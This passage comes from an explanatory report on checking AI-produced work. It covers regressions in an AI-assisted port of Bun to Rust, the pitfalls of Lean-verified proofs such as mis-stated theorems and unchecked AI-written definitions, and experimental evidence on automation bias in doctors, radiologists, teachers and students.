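The rewrite had 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer did. The team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In simplified form, one pair of lines was:

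```
Zig:   assert(add_file(path) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(add_file(path) == expected)
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check that it is in the right place. But Rust removes everything inside `debug_assert!` from the version that users receive, so that version never added the file. The translation would look faithful to a reviewer comparing the two lines in a diff. The developers' own version worked because it keeps the line.

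Another regression was easier to see but hard to test for. Claude had used a placeholder for the size of a storage block, which lowered the number of filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed. A comment in the code marked the size as a placeholder, but a reviewer would have had to find that line among a million others.

Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the old version that the new one fixes. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he has an interest in the project looking good. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude Code tool already ran on the new Bun and that barely anyone noticed the change. The first claim is easy to check, and Willison (2026) found support for it by searching his own copy of the tool, which contained a Bun version number that was not yet public. That finding doesn't support the claim that barely anyone noticed.

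A port is unusually well suited to testing. The old program already showed what the new one should do, and the tests didn't depend on either language. But when an agent writes a new feature, someone first has to decide what the feature should do, as with the underscores.

### What Lean confirms

A test covers only the cases it tries, but a mathematical theorem can cover infinitely many. According to Lean's documentation, every step in a formal proof has to follow from earlier definitions and theorems, all the way down to basic axioms. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks this. If the proof passes, the reader can know that the theorem is true without following the proof.

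The reader does need to know what the theorem is. Here is a statement in Lean that looks like the twin prime conjecture, which holds that pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 never run out:

```lean
theorem twin_primes :
  ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime ∧ p - n ≥ 0
```

The statement seems to mean that for every whole number n, there is a prime p at least as large as n such that p + 2 is also prime. But ℕ, Lean's type for natural numbers, has no negative numbers, so Lean defines 3 − 10 as 0. The condition "p − n ≥ 0" is therefore always true, and p = 3 works for every n. Lean would correctly accept the short proof, but that proof would show only that 3 and 5 are prime.

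Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician experienced with Lean, gives an example of the opposite mistake, a formal statement that is accidentally false. Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ never equals zⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Someone who writes this in Lean for all natural numbers has included 0, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will never accept a proof of it, and that failure may lead someone to notice the mistake. When a statement is accidentally too easy, like the one about twin primes, there is no such failure to reveal the mistake.

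The kernel is a program and can have bugs. Lean has had at least one that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it won't accept a false theorem. Running a second, separately written checker on the same proof greatly reduces this risk. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent checkers had passed the code by 21 November, while further tests and mathematicians' own assessment were still to come.

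### How much a person still has to read

Sometimes a person has little left to read. One 2026 release of AI-written proofs came with a file listing its twelve main results, each with the name and location of the matching Lean statement and the axioms it uses. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, observes that a mathematician can check whether the Lean code matches the papers by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The list of axioms is useful because Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a careless or dishonest author could assume the difficult part.

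Other statements depend on long chains of definitions. Experts have checked the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library, but many areas of mathematics aren't in it yet. A Xena post gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom had an AI system prove it in Lean. The statement is a few lines long, but its meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

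According to the post, the successful proof is the best evidence that the definitions are right. If a mistaken definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. This is a good argument, but it rules out only definitions that are too narrow, because a definition loose enough to include every group would make the theorem trivially true.

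A paper can also come with Lean code that proves something other than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

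Someone also has to run the checker. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the post's author to look at the 13 million lines of code. His computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile. He got it to compile after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

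### Checking the statement of VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released independent proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 (miho, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). Anthropic's proof has a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean (Faisal, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, 2026). To know what it proves, a reader has to compare the Lean definitions with the ones mathematicians use, which Lance Fortnow sets out in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

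The theorem is about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

In larger tables, both formulas multiply one number from each row and column, in every possible way, and combine the products. The permanent adds them all, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. A 10-by-10 table has about 3.6 million products. The determinant has a shortcut that avoids computing them all, and the theorem shows that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

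"Shortcut" needs an exact meaning. An algebraic circuit starts from the table's entries and constants, and builds up a formula by adding and multiplying, reusing earlier results as often as it likes. VP contains the families of formulas that need only polynomially many steps, meaning at most some fixed power of the table's size n, and whose degree also grows no faster than that. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such formulas, including the permanent. Computational Complexity gives the number of steps that the permanent needs as at least

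2^(c · (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c > 0. Since n^k equals 2^(k · log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of log n, this exceeds every fixed power of n.

An error in any of these definitions could change the theorem. For example, if the Lean version of a circuit couldn't reuse earlier results, the proof would establish something weaker under the same name. Anthropic's paper covers every field (a number system with the usual rules of arithmetic), including those where 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are the same in those fields, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. The theorem must therefore use a different formula there, and a reader who expected the Lean statement to include only the permanent would have to work out why it doesn't.

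Fortnow published his explanation the day after the release and called the theorem the year's most important result in his field, for now. Lean had confirmed the proof, but on 25 November no human mathematician had yet checked it, according to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026). The case doesn't yet show how long people need to compare the definitions. The second proof also helps with this comparison, because two companies are unlikely to make the same mistake if they wrote their definitions separately.

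Readers can also misunderstand a correct statement. VP ≠ VNP resembles P ≠ NP, the more famous conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The new theorem doesn't settle P ≠ NP, because ordinary computers may be able to do things that algebraic circuits can't. Announcements can obscure such differences. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI claimed less in its paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow than its announcement had suggested, and that the company said it would not claim the million-dollar prize.

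A machine-checked proof doesn't give anyone an understanding of why the theorem is true. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them himself. Lean's verification is enough for someone who only needs to use the theorem.

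### Work that no machine can check this way

A machine can check work only after someone has written down what would make it correct. For most office work, nobody has done this, and doing it would often take at least as long as the work itself. A program can confirm that every finding in Husain's medical report links to a page that exists and that the dates match, but it has no rule for deciding whether a back strain in 2019 contributed to an injury years later. There is also no formal definition of a summary that is fair or that leaves out nothing important.

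Some requirements become clear only when people see the result. The maintainers in METR's study could explain why they disliked a patch, but they hadn't written all those reasons down beforehand as rules for an agent. For the physical education lesson, a program could confirm that the plan lasts 45 minutes and uses six balls, but the teacher would have to judge whether her class could manage it.

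## How often do people accept wrong AI output?

When no program can check whether an AI's output is right, a person has to, and that person may simply accept the output. Psychologists began studying this tendency in people who supervised aircraft and industrial plants, decades before language models existed.

### From cockpits to clinics

In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied how people monitor simulated flights with a computer's help. They distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the computer fails to point out a problem and the person doesn't notice it either. In an error of commission, the computer recommends the wrong action and the person takes it, despite evidence against it. A radiologist using AI could make the first kind by overlooking a tumour that the AI left unmarked, and the second by ordering tests for a harmless spot that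 it marked.

In an experiment published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick gave all participants instruments to monitor, and gave some of them a computer that also monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always right. Participants with the computer missed events that it did not report and followed recommendations that contradicted the instruments. Those without it did better at monitoring. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on AI advice about infectious diseases, quotes the researchers' conclusion that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other information or to think through all the information they have.

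Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied a related problem, complacency, in 1993. Their participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched for malfunctions. People caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They monitored for malfunctions well when that was their only task.

Parasuraman and colleagues also described ten levels of automation, reproduced in Ziadeh and Knoche's *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025). At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 10 it acts alone. Someone who approves an AI's draft before it goes out is working at level 4 or 5.

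Hospitals were already using software that read heart traces and warned about prescriptions, and doctors sometimes accepted its mistakes. *Black Box Warning* mentions a study in which doctors accepted a quarter of the software's incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10% of cases, this led to unnecessary treatment with heart or blood-thinning drugs. In a 2012 systematic review, Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled several studies and estimated that wrong advice from clinical software increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. For example, doctors who would decide wrongly in 20% of cases on their own would do so in about 25% after wrong advice.

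### Three measures that are easy to confuse

The quarter in the heart study is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted. Goddard's 26% instead compares people who received wrong advice with people who received none. Other experiments compare advice from an AI with identical advice from a person.

| Measure | What researchers compare | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | The person's answer and the AI's wrong answer | How many of the AI's errors remain after review |
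| Doing worse than without AI | People's answers with wrong AI advice and with no advice | How many errors the advice caused |
| Treating AI advice differently | Responses to the same advice with an AI label and with another label | Whether people defer to AI in particular |

Someone can do badly on the first measure without showing any automation bias. Suppose a patient with a rare disease has all the symptoms of flu. The AI suggests flu and the doctor agrees, but she would have diagnosed flu without it. The patient is still misdiagnosed, so the first measure is the one that matters to them, but removing the AI would not have prevented the error.

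Studies don't always separate people who were misled by an AI from people who would have made the same mistake without it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors reading breast scans, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) uses a stricter definition. Its participants assessed 20 tissue slides alone and then again with an AI. The study counts only cases in which someone was right alone, saw a wrong AI prediction and changed to a wrong answer.

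It then divides that count by all the assessments people made with AI, including those where the AI was right. The choice of denominator has a large effect on the result. Suppose a study has 1,000 assessments, and the AI is wrong in 100 of them. In 60 of those 100, people had the right answer on their own, and in 20 of those 60 they abandoned it. The rate of automation bias is then 2% of all assessments, 20% of the AI's wrong predictions, or 33% of the wrong predictions where people had the right answer on their own.

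### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

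| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Dratsch said he had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced readers but was surprised that they also affected this group. The group's 45.5% accuracy is a rough figure because five people rated only 12 images each, getting about 27 of 60 ratings correct.

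These results mostly measure how often people follow wrong advice, though a radiologist could also reject the suggestion and choose a different wrong category. They don't show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, because the radiologists saw suggestions on both sets of images being compared. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 70% of the 12 images correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 50 percentage points, but the drop was only about 20 points if those images were difficult and they would have rated 40% correctly. The correct suggestions may also have raised their score on the other images.

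Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that the radiologists' mistakes couldn't harm patients. These differences could bias the result in either direction, because radiologists may take more care with real patients but may also be more suspicious of an AI that is often wrong. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but doesn't estimate how large the effect is in routine screening.

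### How many would have made the same mistake alone?

Measuring how often people accept wrong AI output requires results from people working without AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports 260 voice consultations between thirteen Spanish family doctors and simulated patients chosen to be hard to diagnose. An AI assistant listened and produced possible diagnoses every time, but the doctor could see them in only some consultations. The others provided the results without AI.

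When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. The matches with hidden suggestions must be mistakes that the doctor and the AI made independently. Seeing the suggestion might explain the remaining 17 percentage points, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

Overall, the assistant seemed to help. Doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations where they could see its suggestions and 62.3% of those where they couldn't. The research team has a link to Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, but the team published its data and analysis code.

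In a simpler task from *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise mentions the student's effort, for example, instead of just saying "good job". Participants judged some responses on their own and others with an AI's verdict, which was right 80% of the time.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked normal vessels as aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel). For those scans, the table counts a reading as affected if the radiologist didn't rate the scan as clearly unremarkable, even if they didn't diagnose an aneurysm.

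Sánchez also describes an experiment on errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The last row gives the share of cancers that a typical reader missed when the AI had missed them too.

| Reviewers | What the table counts | With wrong AI output | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish family doctors | Same wrong diagnosis as the AI | 56% | 39% | 17 points (not significant) |
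| Tutors | Wrong verdict | 66% | 52% | 14 points |
| People recruited online | Wrong verdict | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Inexperienced readers of brain scans | Normal scan not rated unremarkable | 77% | 37% | 40 points |
| Moderately experienced readers | The same | 53% | 40% | 13 points |
| Very experienced readers | The same | 37% | 37% | 0 points |
| Breast-screening readers | Missed cancer | 61% | 29% | 32 points |

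The middle columns suggest that much of what looks like deference to AI is ordinary human error on difficult cases. The clearest example is the very experienced readers of brain scans, who failed to rate 37% of the normal scans as unremarkable both with and without AI. Without the unaided readings for comparison, the errors they made with AI would have been attributed to automation bias.

The last column still shows harm for several groups. The harm is especially large for inexperienced readers of brain scans and for the breast-screening readers, though both studies were small. Each of the three groups reading brain scans contributed only 30 readings of scans with false AI findings. Sánchez warns that the breast-screening study deliberately included more AI errors than readers would normally see. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a larger simulated study in which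 wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate in their diagnoses than they were without it.

### Physicians who knew about the risk

Learning how AI systems fail might help people resist wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use other diagnostic resources and choose whether to look at ChatGPT's recommendations.

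Half of the physicians could see the unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

| Measure | Unmodified recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases without errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, and all six cases were about equally hard, the second group would have diagnosed about 62% of the three cases with errors correctly, compared with 90.5% in the first group. Most of these physicians therefore still reached the right diagnosis when the AI's recommendation contained an error, but many more got it wrong than in the first group.

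The trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't make physicians immune to wrong AI advice. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because all the physicians had taken it. It also doesn't show that physicians given bad advice did worse than they would have without AI, because the comparison group had the benefit of good advice, which physicians working without AI would also lack.

### The same mistake with two labels

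In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people defer to AI in particular. They showed 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece the same mistake and changed only who had supposedly made it.

Each teacher saw one piece of student work in her own subject, with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 from either a colleague or an AI. A checklist marked each of the answer's five parts as right or wrong. In the harsh version, four parts were right, so the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so it deserved a 2. The teacher then gave her own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved grade. A teacher who kept the suggested 5 would be off by 3 points in either version.

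When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' grades were off by an average of 1.39 points if the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.59 points if it came from an AI. The study's headline figure of 22% comes from a regression analysis, which estimated that the AI label added 0.30 points to the error. The raw difference between the averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the suggested grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

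Even teachers who thought they were checking a colleague's grading left almost half of the three-point error uncorrected, although the right grade was nearly obvious from the checklist. Labeling the suggested grade as AI output increased the uncorrected error by a fairly small amount. Every teacher saw a suggested grade, so the study can't show how much better they would have done without one.

The title of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* is too broad, because the difference appeared only for harsh grades and teachers didn't report trusting the AI more. Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that teachers rated the AI as less fair, competent and accountable than a colleague. The label had the strongest effect on younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers.

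People's general attitudes to AI may still affect how well they catch its errors. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) surveyed people about AI and automation, then invited them a week later to a seemingly unrelated task. The 2,784 people who completed it checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had planted four types of error, modelled on real language model mistakes, and compared people's answers with experts' answers. People who had been more sceptical of AI in the survey found the errors more reliably. The experiment measured how often people left wrong output uncorrected, but it didn't compare AI suggestions with human ones, so the same scepticism might also have helped people check a colleague's work.

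Physicians may treat AI and human advice similarly. Sánchez describes an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If physicians do treat the two similarly, a hospital would not reduce overreliance by replacing an AI with a second doctor who made the same mistakes.

People can also give evidence less weight when it is labelled as AI output. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) surveyed 372 Danish family doctors about imaginary patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The doctors first gave their diagnosis and treatment. Some then saw an AI prediction and others saw the result of a dipstick, a common urine test, before answering again. The two were equally accurate, but doctors changed their beliefs 41% less in response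 to the AI. As a rough illustration, if a positive dipstick raised a doctor's estimate of infection from 40% to 60%, the AI prediction would raise it only to about 52%. About a third of the doctors largely ignored the AI.

This study compared AI with dipsticks, which the doctors had used for years, rather than with a person. The doctors might respond similarly to any new test. Despite their caution, the AI prediction increased antibiotic prescribing. Huang and colleagues attribute the increase to other mistakes in how doctors used the prediction, including treating positive and negative predictions as equally informative when they weren't.

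### When people rely on AI too little

Chen and colleagues also measured underreliance. The tutors in their experiment gave the wrong verdict on 21% of the responses that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 13% for the people recruited online.

| For every 20 responses (16 with right AI verdicts, 4 with wrong ones) | Tutors | People recruited online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts gained where the AI was right | 0.7 | 1.4 |
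| Correct verdicts lost where the AI was wrong | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 80% | 80% |

The tutors accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes than the other participants did, but they gained almost nothing from using it, while the others benefited. Either group would have done better by accepting every verdict unread, even though it would then have caught none of the AI's mistakes.

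That advice would be dangerous with a less accurate AI. If people kept responding the same way, the tutors would stop benefiting once about 24% of the verdicts were wrong, and the other participants once about 29% were. The tutors were also not obviously experts at this task. Their average age was 22, and without AI they were no more accurate than people recruited online. Their results may therefore show how overconfident people use AI rather than how experts do.

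Radiologists are a better test of expertise. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, paid 227 of them to assess chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both, depending on the experimental condition. The researchers judged their answers against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

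The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their average performance, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. Their performance improved when the AI's prediction was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain. It also improved in cases where the radiologists themselves were unsure, but got worse where they were confident.

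Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as giving an AI's information too much weight relative to one's own. They found that radiologists did the opposite, which they call automation neglect. But neglect alone can't explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists' assessments worse, because in the paper's model, someone who merely gives good information too little weight should still benefit from it a little.

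The harm comes from a second mistake, treating the AI's opinion as independent of one's own. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray raises it to 75%, or odds of three to one. The AI also reports 75%, because it detected the same shadow. The radiologist has learned almost nothing new and should stay near 75%. If she treats the AI's report as independent evidence, she triples the odds again, to nine to one, and becomes 90% sure. She can make this mistake even while giving the AI less weight than it deserves.

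Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these errors, it would be best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by AI. This result depends on how the radiologists in the experiment used the AI's predictions. They also calculate that many more patients would benefit from a radiologist working with AI if radiologists learned to combine the predictions correctly with their own information.

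*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result with complex written cases that needed a full diagnosis. Fifty physicians worked through the cases with their usual reference material, and half could also use GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The effect of giving physicians GPT-4 could plausibly be anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. The trial didn't measure why physicians didn't benefit more. They may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the model poor questions.

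*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave AI predictions too little weight overall, but also worked less hard when the AI was confident. An organisation that sees its staff often override the AI could therefore wrongly conclude that they are checking its work carefully.

### Experts doing their own work

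In their survey, Ziadeh and Knoche count nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many experiments recruit people with no experience of the task and no reason to care about the result, and Ziadeh and Knoche think this explains part of the disagreement.

Five of the studies that found automation bias used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. These workers judged questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and they had an incentive to finish quickly. Two others recruited people with relevant expertise but gave them an unfamiliar task, such as asking medical students to label articles by topic. Ziadeh and Knoche found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did something close to their own work, and these included all four studies that found little or no automation bias.

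This pattern is plausible, but it rests on very few studies, and the reported groups add up to ten positive results, not nine. Counting studies this way also gives a small study that could easily have missed an effect the same weight as a large one. The studies with online workers also differed in that many asked people to make predictions about the future, which are harder to check than statements about the present.

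The mammography experiment fits their explanation least well. Radiologists read mammograms for a living, yet even the most experienced rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The teachers in Greece were also grading work in their own subjects, but no students were waiting for the grades, and each teacher's reward for completing the survey was a €0.50 donation to charity.

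## Why do reviewers miss errors when the evidence is in front of them?

The teachers in Greece left much of the grading error uncorrected even though they had the checklist. A reviewer who leaves an error uncorrected may not have looked at the evidence, may have looked without taking it in, or may have understood it but trusted the machine more. An experiment on prescribing distinguishes these possibilities better than most studies do, because the software recorded what people opened.

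### Who opened the drug reference

In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), 120 Australian medical students near the end of their degrees prescribed for invented patients. Each scenario listed three or eight medicines, one of which could seriously harm the patient. The students had to prescribe all the others. A drug reference inside the software contained everything they needed to identify the dangerous medicine.

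In some scenarios, the software correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In others, it failed to warn about that medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. In the rest, the warnings were switched off. The researchers told students that warnings could be wrong and that they should believe the reference if the two disagreed. Students had no time limit.

| | Warnings off | Correct warning | Wrong warning |
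|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the page on the dangerous medicine | 47% | 44% | 15% |
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 47% | 8% | 77% |
| The same, among those who opened the page | 35% | 8% | 46% |
| The same, among those who did not | 57% | 9% | 83% |

Wrong warnings raised the share of students who prescribed the dangerous medicine by 30 percentage points. Most of the rise came from students who never opened the page and did much worse than similar students without warnings. They had only their own knowledge to go on, and they seem to have used less of it than the students without warnings did. Far fewer students opened the page when they got wrong warnings, but this accounts for only about 7 to 12 of the 30 points, depending on the calculation. If students had opened the page as rarely as they did with wrong warnings, but otherwise performed as they did without warnings, about 54% would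 have prescribed the medicine.

The false warning may also have drawn attention away from the other medicines, because a student who believed she had found the one dangerous medicine had less reason to check the rest. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the causes, because both kinds of mistake were possible in the same scenario.

### Looking without taking it in

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's influential explanation, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), is that people who trust a system too much give less attention to the information that would expose its mistakes. They may look at that information less often, or look at it without processing it. The paper found complacency when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with monitoring the machine for their attention.

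The prescribing experiment supports the claim that people look less. In scenarios where students opened any reference, they spent 34% of their time reading references when warnings were off, 27% when warnings were wrong, and 18% when warnings were correct. The students had only one task, so people can look less even without competing tasks.

The evidence that reviewers look without processing what they see is weaker. When the warnings were wrong, 46% of the students who opened the right page still prescribed the dangerous medicine, and Lyell and colleagues suggest that these students had withdrawn mental effort. However, 35% made the same mistake with warnings off, when there was no machine to defer to. Failing to connect drug information to a particular patient is an ordinary error. The 46% comes from only 37 cases, so the difference could easily be chance.

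In a separate analysis, the researchers found that students who missed the dangerous medicine experienced less mental load than those who caught it. This fits the attention account, but the lower load could also be a result of missing the danger, since a student who notices a conflict between a medicine and a patient's condition has more to think about.

### Weak and strong automation bias

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of automation bias. Weak automation bias is following a machine without consulting available evidence that contradicts it. Strong automation bias is following it despite being aware of that evidence. A manager would show weak bias if she accepted the $4.21 million revenue figure without opening the query behind it, which uses the wrong quarter. She would show strong bias if she read the query, noticed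 the wrong quarter and accepted the figure anyway because the agent is usually right.

Weak automation bias has been compared to negligence, and strong bias has been described as an unjustified transfer of trust to the machine. Neither label applies if the reviewer had no fair chance to check. A reviewer who has to approve 60 changes in a day but has time to check only 24 may miss errors because of her workload, and blaming her psychology would be misleading.

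Many experiments don't show whether people failed to read the evidence or read it and discounted it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight simulation by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist instructed pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of the pilots using it did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. The instruments contradicted the advice, but that result alone doesn't show how many pilots had read them or how many of those had discounted them.

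In the prescribing experiment, students saw a false warning about a safe medicine in 227 scenarios and wrongly left the medicine out in 147. They hadn't opened the page that would have cleared it in 96 of those 147 scenarios, but they had in the other 51. So at most about a third of these mistakes were strong bias, unless some students who hadn't opened the page already knew from their training that the warning was wrong. The true share is probably lower, because some of the 51 may have involved misreading the page, and in others the student may have thought that leaving a medicine out was the safer choice.

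### Is the evidence too hard to check?

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies to find out when automation bias occurs. They found it in people who were multitasking, which the prevailing view held was necessary, and also in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis, when checking the machine was complex. This suggests that people defer to the machine when checking it would require them to find and combine a lot of information.

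The studies differed in many other ways, though, and few tested whether people made significantly more errors with the machine than without it. The prescribing experiment varied complexity directly. Its harder scenarios had eight medicines and nine other facts about the patient, such as allergies and test results, while the easier ones had three of each. The researchers had already reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* that neither complexity nor interruptions affected automation bias. When the warnings were wrong, 75% of students prescribed the dangerous medicine in the harder scenarios and 79% in the easier ones.

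This is evidence against the idea that people always defer more when they have more material to check. It is weaker evidence against the idea that difficulty matters. So many students failed in the easier scenarios that there was little room for them to do worse in the harder ones, and a longer list adds more checks without necessarily making any single check harder. The maze experiments varied the difficulty of the check itself, and people relied less on wrong answers when the evidence was easier to use.

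### Rare errors are easier to miss

People who search for something rare often miss it when it appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, when Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

The low-prevalence effect also occurs in experts. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe inserted the same cancer cases into radiologists' normal work, where cancer is rare, and into a test where it was common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% in the test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* says the effect also occurs in airport screeners and drivers, and calls it stubborn.

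When targets are rare, people are more likely to miss them. One cause is that they stop searching sooner, and another is that they need stronger evidence before they report a target. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that people typically make fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct detections when targets are rare, which one would expect if they had become more cautious about reporting them.

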